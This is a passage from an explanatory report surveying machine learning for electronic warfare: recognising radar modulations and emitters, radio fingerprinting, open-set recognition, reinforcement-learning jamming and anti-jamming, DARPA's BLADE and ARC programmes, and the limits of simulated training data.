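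The set-up may have handicapped the networks, because the team scaled each sequence so that its largest sample was 1. This removed the overall signal strength, the one quantity an energy detector relies on. The 1% false-alarm rate is also high for continuous listening. At about 4,100 sequences a second, a detector on an empty channel would report about 41 false signals a second.

### Recognising the modulation

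Once a receiver has found a signal, a classifier can choose its modulation from a list. In theory, the best method is to calculate how probable the received samples would be under each modulation and pick the one that makes them most probable. As Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G*, a survey, this takes a lot of computation. Engineers therefore often designed features by hand, such as statistics of the signal's strength and phase, and gave those to a simple classifier.

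Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace radar modulation recognition back to the 1980s in their survey, *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*. In 2004, a classifier with hand-designed features reached 87.4% accuracy on ten radar modulations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB. Twenty years later, a convolutional network exceeded 94% at −12 dB, where the signal is about 50 times weaker relative to the noise. The main change was that deep networks learned their own features. But the two tests used different signals, so the improvement is hard to measure.

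Modern networks either work directly on the I and Q samples or take a spectrogram as input. Those that use the samples often have convolutional layers for short patterns and recurrent or attention layers for longer ones. A spectrogram is an image with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing the power. A pulse that sweeps steadily upward in frequency appears as a slanted line, which image-recognition networks detect easily, while a phase code leaves only faint breaks in the texture.

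Most groups have tested their networks on private simulated signals. In *AIMC-Spec*, Cocks, Dreo and colleagues (2026) instead retrained five published methods on the same public set of simulated pulses. The set contains 15 frequency and 15 phase modulations at five noise levels from −6 to +6 dB.

| Method | Accuracy in its original test | Mean accuracy on all 30 types | Mean accuracy on the 15 frequency types |
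|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-removing network followed by an image classifier | 91.2% at −10 dB, 12 types | 66.9% | 88.0% |
| Vision transformer on phase images | Over 92% at −16 dB, 6 types | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| Small convolutional network built from modules | 98.6% at 0 dB, 13 types | 59.7% | 83.1% |
| Denoising autoencoder followed by a convolutional network | Over 95% at −9 dB, 12 types | 53.4% | 79.0% |
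| Five-layer convolutional network | 96.7% at −6 dB, 6 types | 32.6% | 65.8% |

Random guessing among 30 types would score about 3%, so all five methods learned something, but they scored far below their original figures. The best rose only from 57.4% at −6 dB to 74.3% at +6 dB. Part of the drop comes from the longer list of types, many of which resemble each other, and part may come from the images. Each method originally had its own way of turning pulses into pictures, but some of these transforms produced distorted pictures of the new pulses, so Cocks and colleagues gave every method a standard spectrogram. The comparison between networks is therefore fair, but it may understate how well the complete systems perform.

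Figures in decibels may also not match between versions of the dataset. The current version measures the signal's power over the pulse alone, while an earlier version included the empty padding around it. A pulse that filled half its window and was labelled 0 dB under the old rule would be labelled 3 dB under the new one.

Phase codes cause many of the remaining errors. In one study that Huang and colleagues review, a network misclassified about 27% of pulses that used the P1 phase code as P4, a related code. Most of these networks also assume that only one signal is present at a time. Some groups have trained networks to label two overlapping radar signals, usually from a short list of modulations.

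White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026) point out in *RadarML* that very few papers in this field still use recorded signals, and that papers define the same modulations differently. Their public dataset holds about two million radar pulses, covering 12 modulations, which they transmitted across a shielded test chamber and recorded on three receiver channels.

### What an average accuracy hides

Researchers usually report one accuracy figure averaged over many noise levels. In *BR-FiLM*, a study of communications signals, Tahi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how much this average can hide. They used a popular simulated dataset with 11 modulations at 20 signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB, and modified a standard network to adjust its internal features to this ratio. In the main experiment they gave the network the true ratio, which a receiver in the field would not have. They also trained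 a version that estimated the ratio from the samples.

| Network | All noise levels | 0 dB and below | Above 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 61.8% | 37.1% | about 92% |
| Modified, with the true ratio | 67.7% | 46.4% | about 94% |
| Modified, with its own estimate | 62.7% | 37.9% | about 93% |

The last column follows from the other two, since every noise level had the same number of test signals. The 67.7% average combines near-perfect recognition of strong signals with frequent failure on weak ones. Errors on weak signals matter a great deal to a patrol aircraft, because its crew would like to recognise a radar from as far away as possible. Nearly all the gain on weak signals disappeared when the network had to estimate the ratio itself.

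The average also depends on the range of signal-to-noise ratios that the testers chose. A quarter of the ratios in this dataset lie below −10 dB. *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) reports that all methods perform about equally there, because the noise has corrupted the features that distinguish one modulation from another. Adding more such ratios would lower every network's average, even though the networks themselves were the same. Suman and Qu's *Cross-Validated Cross-Channel Self-Attention and Denoising for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026) reports a similar mean of 62.6%, but on 24 modulations and 26 signal-to-noise ratios, so the two averages are not comparable. A graph of accuracy against signal-to-noise ratio avoids most of this problem.

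### Recognising a radar's mode and type

A radar's operating mode shows mainly in how its pulses change over time, so programs that recognise the mode take as input a sequence of pulse descriptor words from one emitter, after deinterleaving. They typically use the frequency, the pulse width and the interval between pulses. Researchers have tried recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers for this task.

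In *Semi-Supervised Radar Work Mode Recognition Based on Contrastive Learning*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated six radar modes, each with its own combination of patterns. In one mode, the interval between pulses rose and fell smoothly, the frequency stayed constant for a while and then jumped, and the pulse width cycled through set values. Each sequence had 4,000 pulses.

Labelling such data is expensive, so the team gave the network ten unlabelled sequences for every labelled one. It made copies of each unlabelled sequence with some of the pulses blanked out. Training then moved copies of the same sequence closer together in the embedding space and moved different sequences apart. This is the same principle as the metric learning in the deinterleaving work, but it does not require mode labels.

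The study measured poor reception by the share of pulses that the receiver missed or wrongly added, rather than across a range of signal-to-noise ratios, since a weak signal causes missed pulses. The network made no mistakes with up to 20% of pulses missing, but its accuracy fell to 83.3% at 30% missing and 50% at 40% missing. False pulses did not reduce accuracy, even at a 50% share. Sun and colleagues explain that a missing pulse permanently removes information, while a false pulse leaves the real ones in place.

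83.3% and 50% are five-sixths and three-sixths, and other methods in the same test often scored close to a multiple of one-sixth. Because the six modes were equally common, this suggests that a network tends to stop recognising a whole mode at once. With 30% of pulses missing, the errors came from confusing two modes, one with smoothly varying intervals between pulses and one with jittered intervals. Removing pulses merges neighbouring intervals, which makes a smooth variation look irregular. For a crew, this is worse than the same number of errors spread evenly across modes, because the system could misidentify one particular activity, such as tracking, nearly every time.

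The same kind of sequence can also reveal the type of radar. *A Masked Representation Alignment-Based Self-Supervised Learning Method for Radar Emitter Recognition* (Zuo, Ren and Li, 2026) is unusual in using real intercepts, which satellites collected from ships and land radars. At least two analysts labelled each sequence by comparing its measurements with an intelligence database, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers first trained a transformer on unlabelled sequences by hiding half of each one and having the network predict features of the hidden part. They then trained it on 200 labelled examples per radar type.

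The transformer scored 99.25% on five simulated radar types. On real data it scored over 95% on two sets, with 13 and 14 types, but only 86.7% on a third set with 11 types. Without the first stage of training on unlabelled intercepts, the same network scored 76.6% on that third set. Many of the fully trained network's errors came from confusing a radar with its improved successor, which uses very similar frequencies and pulse intervals. Accuracy also fell to 71.4% for sequences of fewer than 32 pulses, which a receiver may get when a radar's beam sweeps past quickly. The analysts had removed every sequence they could not label with confidence, so the test left out some of the hardest cases.

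### Identifying the individual transmitter

Two radars of the same model can be designed to send the same pulses when in the same mode. Specific emitter identification, also called radio fingerprinting, tries to distinguish them by flaws in their hardware. A transmitter's frequency comes from an oscillator, typically one built around a vibrating crystal, and no two crystals vibrate at exactly the same rate. In a radio set to 2.45 gigahertz, an error of one part in a million shifts the signal by 2,450 hertz. The amplifier should multiply the signal by a constant factor, but that factor falls near its maximum output, which distorts the signal slightly differently in each unit. Filters also differ, especially at the edges of the band they let through.

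These differences are small compared with the modulation, so a classifier needs the raw samples rather than pulse descriptor words. If it works, fingerprinting could help with the sorting problem, because a radar that changes its frequency and timing from pulse to pulse still has the same amplifier. Fingerprinting could also expose a transmitter that imitates another.

In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded radar-like pulses from 12 software-defined radios of the same model. They bought the radios in a single batch, which made them harder to tell apart because such units tend to be very similar. The team made the task easier in one respect by setting each radio's filter to 20 megahertz and sending a 40-megahertz sweep through it, so that the ends of the sweep fell where the filters differ most. A second waveform was a pulse of constant frequency.

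They trained two convolutional networks and a simpler method that compressed each pulse to 50 numbers and compared it with its nearest neighbours. Each network received up to 1,000 pulses per radio, with noise added to give signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 30 dB. Each method's score was its F1 averaged over the 12 radios. The better network exceeded 0.98 at 25 dB on both the plain pulse and the sweep. At 10 dB it reached 0.71 on the plain pulse and 0.57 on the sweep, and at 0 dB every method was close to random guessing (about 0.08). The simpler method reached only 0.56 on the sweep even at 30 dB.

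In the patrol aircraft example, the aircraft had to come within 9 kilometres of the radar to reach 25 dB, but only within 160 kilometres to reach 0 dB. Stronger radars and better antennas would increase both distances, but a crew would still need to be much closer to fingerprint a radar than to detect it. Combining many pulses from one stream might help, since the test classified each pulse separately.

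The scores at high ratios also need some caution. Each radio had one four-second recording per waveform, and the team drew both the training and test pulses from these recordings. If anything else had changed between recordings, such as a radio's temperature, the network could have used that as a clue. Accuracy can also fall when the receiver or the radio channel changes.

### Open-set recognition

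All the classifiers above choose from a fixed list of answers, so a network can confidently identify an unknown transmitter as a known one. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), who work at the research centre of the American defence company RTX, describe this problem in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*.

Suppose a network is trained to recognise three radars. A pulse from radar A produces raw scores of 8, 1 and 0, which a formula converts into shares of confidence, giving 99.9% to A. A pulse from a radar that was not in the training data produces scores of 2, −5 and −6. All three scores are low, so the pulse fits none of the known radars well. But the formula uses only the differences between the scores, which are the same for both pulses, so the network again reports radar A with 99.9% confidence.

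Open-set recognition adds one more possible answer. With $N$ known classes, the classifier $f$ should give

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if the true class } y \text{ is one of } 1,\dots,N \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

although its training data contain only the $N$ known classes. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) applies this definition to the radio signals of drones, where new models keep appearing.

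#### Thresholds and distances

The simplest approach is to reject a signal when its largest share of confidence is too small, but this fails in the example above. The energy score, an alternative that Mondal and Sundaramoorthi favour, uses the level of the scores as well as the differences. For raw scores $z_k$, its usual form is

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

This gives −8.0 for the pulse from radar A and −2.0 for the unknown one. With a threshold of −5, the system accepts the first pulse and labels the second as unknown. Some methods also cap unusually large values inside the network before calculating the energy, because unfamiliar inputs often produce them. None of this requires retraining the classifier.

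Other methods use distances in an embedding space. Each known emitter gets a reference point, often the average position of its training signals. Suppose radar A's reference point is at (0, 0), radar B's is at (4, 0), and the system accepts signals within a distance of 1. A pulse at (0.6, 0.5) is 0.8 from A, so the system labels it A. A pulse at (1.5, 1.5) is 2.1 from A and 2.9 from B, so the system labels it unknown. Without the distance limit, it would label the second pulse A because A's reference point is nearest. *Open Set RF Fingerprinting Identification* (Cai, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses two networks instead. One predicts the most likely known device, and the other, trained to compare pairs of signals, then checks the match.

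The hard part is choosing the threshold. Engineers can set it from known signals alone, for example so that the system wrongly rejects 5% of them. They can't calculate from those signals how many unknown ones the system will wrongly accept, because that depends on transmitters nobody has recorded. Earlier studies found that performance varied greatly with which transmitters researchers treated as known and unknown. Many methods also need sample unknowns for tuning. On a public fingerprinting dataset, Mondal and Sundaramoorthi tuned theirs without any and report results comparable to those of methods tuned on real unknowns. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) warns that a threshold may also become unreliable when engineers move the system to another receiver.

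Mondal and Sundaramoorthi want the system to flag a signal as "unknown" both when it comes from a new transmitter and when it comes from a known one whose signal has changed in a way that the training data did not cover. A radar that switches to settings saved for wartime would be an example of the second case. The crew would want to know about the change, but could not tell from the flag alone whether it had met a new radar or a known one whose signal had changed.

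#### Missed unknowns and false unknowns

A stricter threshold catches more unknown emitters but also rejects more known ones. In an invented example, an aircraft sorts 1,000 pulse streams on a flight, and 20 of them come from radars missing from its library. A strict threshold catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly labels 5% of the other 980 as unknown, or 49. A looser one catches 12 and wrongly labels 1% as unknown, or about 10. The strict threshold therefore catches six more unknowns but raises 39 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing an unknown is more than about 6.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

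A false unknown is a known signal that the system flags as unknown. Someone has to examine it, and if it came from a missile radar, the delay in choosing a known countermeasure could be fatal. A missed unknown is a new signal that the system gives a known identity. Because it looks like an ordinary identification, the system may choose a jamming technique meant for another radar, and the false identity can contribute to a mistaken attack. Nobody has a reason to save the recording, so the new radar may stay out of the library and be misidentified again on the next flight. A strict threshold is more practical for an aircraft on a reconnaissance mission, when there is time to examine false unknowns, than for a fighter whose equipment must respond within a second.

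## Can machines learn when to jam and how to withstand jamming?

An aircraft that has identified a radar still has to choose a response. DARPA notes that preprogrammed countermeasures, like emitter libraries, work less well against programmable radars. A program could instead try responses and learn from the results. A radio or radar under jamming can likewise learn which frequencies and power levels get through.

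### State, actions, reward and opponent

In reinforcement learning, the state is the information the program has before it acts, and the actions are its options. After each action, it receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training tries to find the policy with the highest total reward over time. For a radio, the state could be whether its last message got through, the actions could be the channels it can use, and the reward could be 1 for a delivered message and 0 for a lost one. For a jammer, the state might be the target's last observed mode, the actions might be the available jamming techniques, and the reward might be an estimate of the disruption.

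The opponent determines the reward for each action. A radio may face a jammer that changes its behaviour whenever the radio does, whereas a thermostat learning to heat a room deals with fixed physical laws.

Q-learning, the simplest common method, keeps a table with a value $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. The value estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. After each action the program updates one entry:

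$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the new state, $\gamma$ the discount on future rewards and $\alpha$ the learning rate.

Suppose a radio has three channels and a jammer has just blocked its last message. The table gives channel 2 a value of 0.5 in this state. The radio tries channel 2 and the message arrives, so the reward is 1. In the new state, "last message got through", the best value in the table is 0.6. With a discount of 0.9, this experience suggests that channel 2 was worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 1.54$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves the old value a tenth of the way there:

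$$0.5 + 0.1 \times (1.54 - 0.5) = 0.604$$

If the jammer had blocked this message too, and the best value in the "blocked" state were 0.5, the new value would be 0.495. Each message changes the table only slightly, which limits the effect of luck but means the program needs many messages to learn. A channel that always worked would end up with a value of 10, because $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$.

The program usually takes the action with the highest value. It occasionally picks one at random, since otherwise it might never detect that another channel has become better.

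### A radio that learns to stay quiet

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a radio facing a jammer that listens before it transmits. The jammer acts when the power it detects exceeds a threshold. It raises the threshold after jamming, to save energy, and lowers it after a time slot without jamming. The radio can't observe the threshold, only whether the jammer hit its last transmission, and it chooses among 101 power levels. Its reward is the data rate the channel could carry, which depends on the signal's power relative to noise and jamming together (the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, or SINR).

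The program learned to transmit at a power just low enough to stay below the threshold. The jammer moved every 5,000 episodes, each 200 time slots long, which changed how well it received the radio's signal. When reception improved, the jamming rate jumped, then fell again as the program lowered its transmit power.

With a noise-free detector in the jammer, the learned policy earned a total reward of 36,552, against 429 for a radio that always used full power. That baseline is very weak, because full power triggers the jammer in every slot and the jammer is 100 times as powerful as the radio. A fairer comparison, based on the study's settings, is a radio fixed at 39% of full power. It would have avoided jamming in half the episodes and in every second slot of the rest, for a total of about 34,400. Learning therefore gains only about 6% over the best fixed power, and its main advantage is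 that nobody had to work out that power and set it in advance.

With two channels, the learned policy earned 43,737. A radio that kept its power and modulation fixed and switched channels periodically earned 22,195.

### Radars that learn to resist jamming

A radar can avoid jamming by changing frequency unpredictably. Many modern jammers carry a digital radio frequency memory, a device that records a radar's pulses and can play back altered copies. The recorded pulses can also help a jammer predict the radar's next frequencies.

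In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) simulated a radar whose pulses each consist of four parts. Each part uses one of three frequencies, so there are 81 possible sequences. The jammer also picks a frequency for each part, and it succeeds where its frequency matches the radar's.

The team's method counts what the jammer did after each recent history of pulses and uses the counts to predict its next choice. The radar can calculate how all 81 sequences would have fared against that prediction, so a single pulse improves its whole strategy. If $x(a)$ is the probability of using sequence $a$ and $\ell(a)$ is its predicted cost, the new probability is

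$$x_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{x(a)\,e^{-\eta \ell(a)}}{\sum_{b} x(b)\,e^{-\eta \ell(b)}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Take three sequences with equal probabilities, a cost of 1 for the first and 0 for the others, and $\eta = 0.5$. The first sequence drops from 33% to 23%, and each of the others rises to 38%.

Liu and colleagues compared this with two standard methods, a deep Q-network and Exp3. The deep Q-network replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network. Exp3 learns only about the sequence it has just tried and looks for one fixed mix of sequences. The results table gives the number of pulses each method needed to hold an SINR of 3 dB, at which the echo is twice as strong as the noise and jamming together. The times assume the simulated radar's rate of 1,000 pulses a second.

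| Simulated jammer | Opponent modelling | Deep Q-network | Exp3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from three sequences with fixed probabilities | 8 pulses (0.008 seconds) | 40,000 (40 seconds) | 9,000 (9 seconds) |
| Calculates its sequence from the radar's last two pulses | 1,200 (1.2 seconds) | 200,000 (over 3 minutes) | Not reached |
| Favours the two commonest frequencies in those pulses | 2,200 (2.2 seconds) | 1.2 million (20 minutes) | Not reached |

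The first jammer was easy to counter because the radar only had to stay on the third frequency, which the jammer never used. Against the other two jammers, adapting in seconds rather than minutes matters a lot, because a radar that needs 20 minutes to adapt may have lost its target long before then.

The method's speed depends on the jammer following a fixed rule based on a set number of past pulses, and on the radar being able to tell which frequencies the jammer used. If the rule used one more pulse, the number of possible pulse histories would grow at least 81-fold, and the radar would have to learn a reply to each one that occurred.

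In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a radar that first classifies jamming as noise, a single false target or a cluster of false targets, then uses a deep Q-network to pick its waveform. The simulated jammer switched among the three types in a fixed order, in forward and then reverse order, or at random. The network learned faster than SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and made more stable choices. Because SARSA is also a learning method, the comparison does not show how much either improves on a simple rule such as random frequency hopping.

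The team set the rewards by hand. Against noise jamming, the reward was 30 for a clear pulse, −100 for a completely jammed one, and the SINR for a partially jammed one. If partial jamming is ignored, a waveform's expected reward is positive only when its chance of being completely jammed is below 23%. A larger penalty would make the same network choose waveforms more cautiously, so the rewards the team chose partly determine what the radar learns.

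Reinforcement learning can also help before a battle starts. Cai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to position radars so that they cover as much as possible of a 20-by-120-kilometre area despite jammers. Its coverage was comparable to that of genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly improve a set of candidate layouts, and it found its layouts about 7,000 times faster. The jammers do not move, so the study tests planning more than adaptation.

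### Why a policy can fail against a new opponent

Sagduyu and colleagues criticise much of the earlier work for simulating jammers that ignore what the radio does. Against such a jammer, the program only has to learn which channel currently gives the best reward. It never learns that its own behaviour might attract jamming, so the policy fails once the jammer adapts. Exp3, for example, coped with the jammer that used fixed probabilities but never reached the target against the two that reacted to the radar.

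Suppose a radio has two channels. Channel A delivers 2 units of data, channel B delivers 1, and a jammer can block only one channel at a time. If the radio trains against a jammer that always blocks B, it learns to use A every time and delivers 2 units. A jammer that blocks A would then stop all of its data.

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, offers a safer policy: the radio chooses at random, using A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time. If the jammer blocks A, the radio earns $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{2}{3}$ on average. If the jammer blocks B, it earns $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$. No other mix guarantees as much. The jammer's best mix is to block A two-thirds of the time. When both sides use their best mixes, neither can gain by changing alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

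Against the original jammer, which always blocks B, the safe mix earns only two-thirds of a unit, while the specialised policy earns 2. Opponent modelling is meant to achieve the higher payoff, but it can lose badly if the model of the opponent is wrong.

Liu and colleagues list several game-theoretic designs for radar. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a move and the other responds, which suits a jammer that listens before it jams. In fictitious self-play, each side trains against the average of the other's past strategies, which discourages it from specialising against one style. They object that many such methods need too many trials for real-time use, and that some require prior knowledge of the jammer's behaviour.

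Another approach is to train the opponent as well. *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026) describes simulated jammers that used reinforcement learning against a detector trained on normal traffic and on sequential, random and reactive jamming. Three jammers trained separately so that each could develop its own strategy. A detector that kept adapting during use caught 86% to 92% of the jamming, compared with 68% to 76% for the benchmark.

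The adapting detector also pushed the jammers' reward below zero. But that reward is the disruption minus a penalty for being detected, so a negative score doesn't mean the jamming was harmless. The learned jammers had only four power levels and two waveforms, and a real opponent could vary more than that.

### Dividing time between listening and jamming

Listening and jamming need the same equipment, so Casterline and colleagues at Johns Hopkins built a program that decides from moment to moment whether to listen or jam, and on which channels.

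The program starts with a list of possible timing patterns for each emitter and removes those that contradict what it detects. Suppose an emitter might transmit every three, four or five time slots. Detecting it at slot 0 and again at slot 12 rules out five, and detecting it at slot 16 rules out three. The program then predicts a transmission at slot 20 and can listen to other channels in the meantime. While it cannot yet predict the next few slots, it gives priority to listening, and once it can, it gives priority to jamming valuable targets. If several actions have the same expected score, choosing the one whose score varies least helps.

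Casterline and colleagues preferred this design to standard reinforcement learning because engineers can build in what they already know about an opponent, so the program needs less data. The program is less flexible, though, because it can't discover a pattern that its designers left off the list.

The program ran in 1,000 simulations with 24 channels and eight emitters, each worth 1 to 4 points whenever the program jammed it. On average, it scored higher than random jamming but lower than a strategy with perfect knowledge of every emitter's pattern. That strategy is only a benchmark, because it requires knowing the future. In a separate test, the program worked out the emitters' frequency ranges and timing faster than random scanning.

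The simulated emitters were much more orderly than real ones. Every signal was periodic and stayed within one continuous range of channels, and no two signals shared a channel at the same time. The simulation also assumed that the program could tell which emitter had sent each pulse it received, but the newest methods for this task, called deinterleaving, still make many mistakes on crowded scenes. The scoring also counted every jammed signal as a success.

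Radars face a similar problem when they divide their time between searching for new targets and tracking known ones. A radar's signal travels to the target and back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. Tracking a target twice as far away with the same precision therefore takes 16 times as long. In *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management*, Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2026) trained a network to divide a fixed amount of time in a simulation with no jammer. During training, the method learned a penalty on time use that discouraged the network from exceeding the limit. The network gave more time to the targets that needed it and stayed within the limit.

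### Did the jamming work?

A radio can check whether its message arrived, and a radar can measure its own SINR, but these checks are imperfect. Sagduyu and colleagues note that a receiver may not always recognise jamming, and they tested a version that used only the total received power. Judging success is much harder for a jammer, because it has to infer its effect from the opponent's later transmissions.

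Suppose, using invented figures, that a radar stops tracking 80% of the time when a jamming technique works, and 30% of the time, for other reasons, when it doesn't. If the technique had an even chance of working, the probability that it worked rises to $0.4/(0.4+0.15)$, or 73%, when the radar stops tracking. A program that gave itself a full reward each time the radar stopped tracking would be wrong in about a quarter of those cases.

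Random errors of this kind mainly slow learning down, but errors that favour one technique can lead the program to learn to use a worse one. Suppose technique A works 60% of the time and technique B only 50%, but the aircraft always turns away when it uses B, and the radar then stops tracking 80% of the time whether or not the jamming works. The program would record a 60% success rate for A and 80% for B, so it would learn to prefer B.

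Deception makes it even harder to assess whether jamming has worked. In range gate pull-off, a jammer sends a false echo that gradually draws the radar's tracking away from the aircraft's true distance. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) describes how jammers have refined this old method with more precise copies of the radar's signal and with optimisation. If the deception works, the radar tracks a target that isn't there. From outside, this can look the same as failed jamming because the radar is still tracking.

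A system in combat may also get very few chances to learn. Haigh, an engineer who co-wrote a textbook on cognitive electronic warfare, warns in *Cognitive RF Systems* (2026) that a rare radar mode may be lethal before anyone has observed it several times. Her approach is to measure the effect of a few countermeasures in a few conditions and use a model to estimate the rest. Because deep networks cannot learn from one new example during a mission, she suggests training the network beforehand, freezing most of it, and retraining only a small final part in flight.

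A system that learns during a mission changes after it has passed its tests, so Haigh argues that testers should validate the learning process as well as the model it produced. They would need to know how quickly the system learns, how stable it remains, and whether it can estimate its own confidence.

*How AI is Rewriting the Rules of EW*, a report in the trade journal JED on an interview with Haigh, notes that armed forces have historically lagged in monitoring whether their actions have the intended effect, so the problem goes beyond software.

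### What became of BLADE and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures

DARPA's two programmes tried to put the whole cycle into one system, from recognising an unfamiliar signal to judging the effect of a countermeasure. BLADE (Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare), for which DARPA invited proposals in July 2010, dealt with communications. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010) lists battlefield radios, command networks and the mobile phones that set off roadside bombs among its targets. At the time, specialists developed countermeasures largely by hand in laboratories, and DARPA's *BLADE* page describes the aim as moving that work into the field.

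In June 2016, Lockheed Martin announced flight tests for BLADE, a DARPA electronic warfare programme. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016) reports that the learning software ran on a Raytheon jamming system aboard a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft. The system collected signals from military radios, mobile phones and data links, and worked to identify and jam adaptive ones. Intelligence Community News' *Lockheed Martin demonstrates adaptive communications jamming* reports that it countered new threats in "minutes, not months". That is a large improvement on laboratory work, but still far too slow for a radar that can change its behaviour within milliseconds. DARPA now lists BLADE as complete.

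Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) applied the same idea to radars. BAE Systems developed the algorithms, then built them into a jamming payload and ran thousands of laboratory tests against radar simulators. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop advanced electronic warfare (EW)* (2016) reports a $13.4 million contract for the third and last phase, which was to make the tests more complex and realistic. DARPA expected to finish in 2018, after which BAE Systems and the military would move the technology into existing equipment.

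Paul Tilghman, a DARPA programme manager, discussed both programmes in *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals. He said tests outside the laboratory were under way and predicted that the technology would be available in five to ten years. He gave no details of the tests because the subject was sensitive, so outsiders can't compare the results with the published simulations.

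Tilghman also argued that electronic warfare is an excellent place to use autonomy. Some responses must come too fast for a person to approve, and jamming isn't lethal in itself, which is one reason US policy treats autonomous electronic attack separately from autonomous weapons that kill. He added that a system can correct a bad decision almost immediately. This is his weakest point, because the system must first detect the mistake, and a jammer often can't determine whether its technique worked.

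Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning for the EA-18G Growler, the US Navy's jamming aircraft, under the Navy's Reactive Electronic Attack Measures programme. Aviation Today's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* reported a target of around 2025 for bringing the technology into the fleet. In the 2026 interview, Haigh said that slow purchasing, long contract timelines and divisions between the military branches were holding back adoption more than any gap in the science.

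## Do results from simulated signals hold in the field?

Outsiders can't easily check Haigh's view that the science is not the main obstacle, because most published accuracy figures come from simulated signals. Accuracy usually drops in studies that change the receiver, the place or the day between training and testing, sometimes by enough to make the system useless.

### Why researchers simulate

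Secrecy is the most obvious reason for the shortage of public data. Agnihotri and Kaur point out that security classification rules and American arms-export controls keep recordings of operational radars out of open research, and *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (2023) gives the same reason.

Simulation is also convenient. Wong, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *The RFML Ecosystem*, a survey of machine learning on radio signals, note that it suits radio better than photography. A simulator can use the same equations that produce a transmitter's waveform, whereas nobody can write an equation for a picture of a cat. Every simulated signal comes with a correct label, while recordings take many hours to collect and label.

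This leaves radar research worse off than research on everyday radios. Both radar datasets in *ELC* (2026), a study of a signal classifier that estimates its own uncertainty, were synthetic, but the study also had signals from 17 drone remote controls. According to *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving*, most groups train their sorting networks on 1,000 to 10 million pulses that they simulated themselves.

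Imperfect transmitters and receivers distort real signals, as do reflections off buildings and terrain, and many of these distortions change over time. Wong and colleagues warn that training environments are usually much cleaner, and that simulations can leave out effects that nobody has modelled accurately.

Laboratory recordings close only part of this gap. White and colleagues recorded the RadarML dataset in a chamber that absorbs reflections, using one device to transmit and receive. The pulses went through real amplifiers and antennas, but no terrain reflected them, and the transmitter and receiver shared a clock, whereas the clocks of separate devices drift apart. Users add artificial noise to test weaker signals.

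Many groups therefore train networks on a mix of simulated and recorded signals. The simulated signals cover waveforms that engineers can describe exactly, and the recorded ones include hardware flaws that they can't. Wong and colleagues consider the right balance an open question.

### The labelling problem

Even a large archive of radar recordings would be hard to train a model on. Scholl and Brüggenwirth (2023), in *Incremental Deinterleaving of Radar Emitters*, point out that real recordings have no true labels for individual pulses. The antenna records only what arrives, and opponents don't disclose what each radar sent. Scholl and Brüggenwirth instead tested their sorting method on simulated signals from 80 types of radar.

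One way around this is to label the recording with an existing sorting algorithm, but the new network then learns that algorithm's mistakes. If a histogram program often splits one radar's pulses into two streams, for example, a network trained on its labels would learn to report two radars.

Testing a network against labels made by the old algorithm hides the errors it copied from that algorithm. Suppose the old algorithm decides whether two pulses share a source and is right 90% of the time. A network that copies it perfectly scores 100% against its labels, although it is right only 90% of the time. Suppose a better network is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the old algorithm's. The two agree when both are right (85.5%) or both are wrong (0.5%), so the better network scores only 86%, and a team relying on these scores would pick the worse network.

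*A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026) is about finding targets in radar echoes rather than sorting pulses, but it describes the same weakness. Deep networks have enough capacity to memorise the wrong labels in a real dataset along with the right ones.

Human analysts can do the labelling instead, as they did for the satellite intercepts that Zuo and colleagues used, but this is slow and leaves out signals the analysts can't identify. An armed force can also record its own radars on a test range, where it knows what each one sent, but it can't do this with an opponent's radars.

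### A new receiver, place or day

Radio fingerprinting gives the clearest measurements of what happens when conditions change, because it relies on such small differences between signals. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels*, write the received signal roughly as

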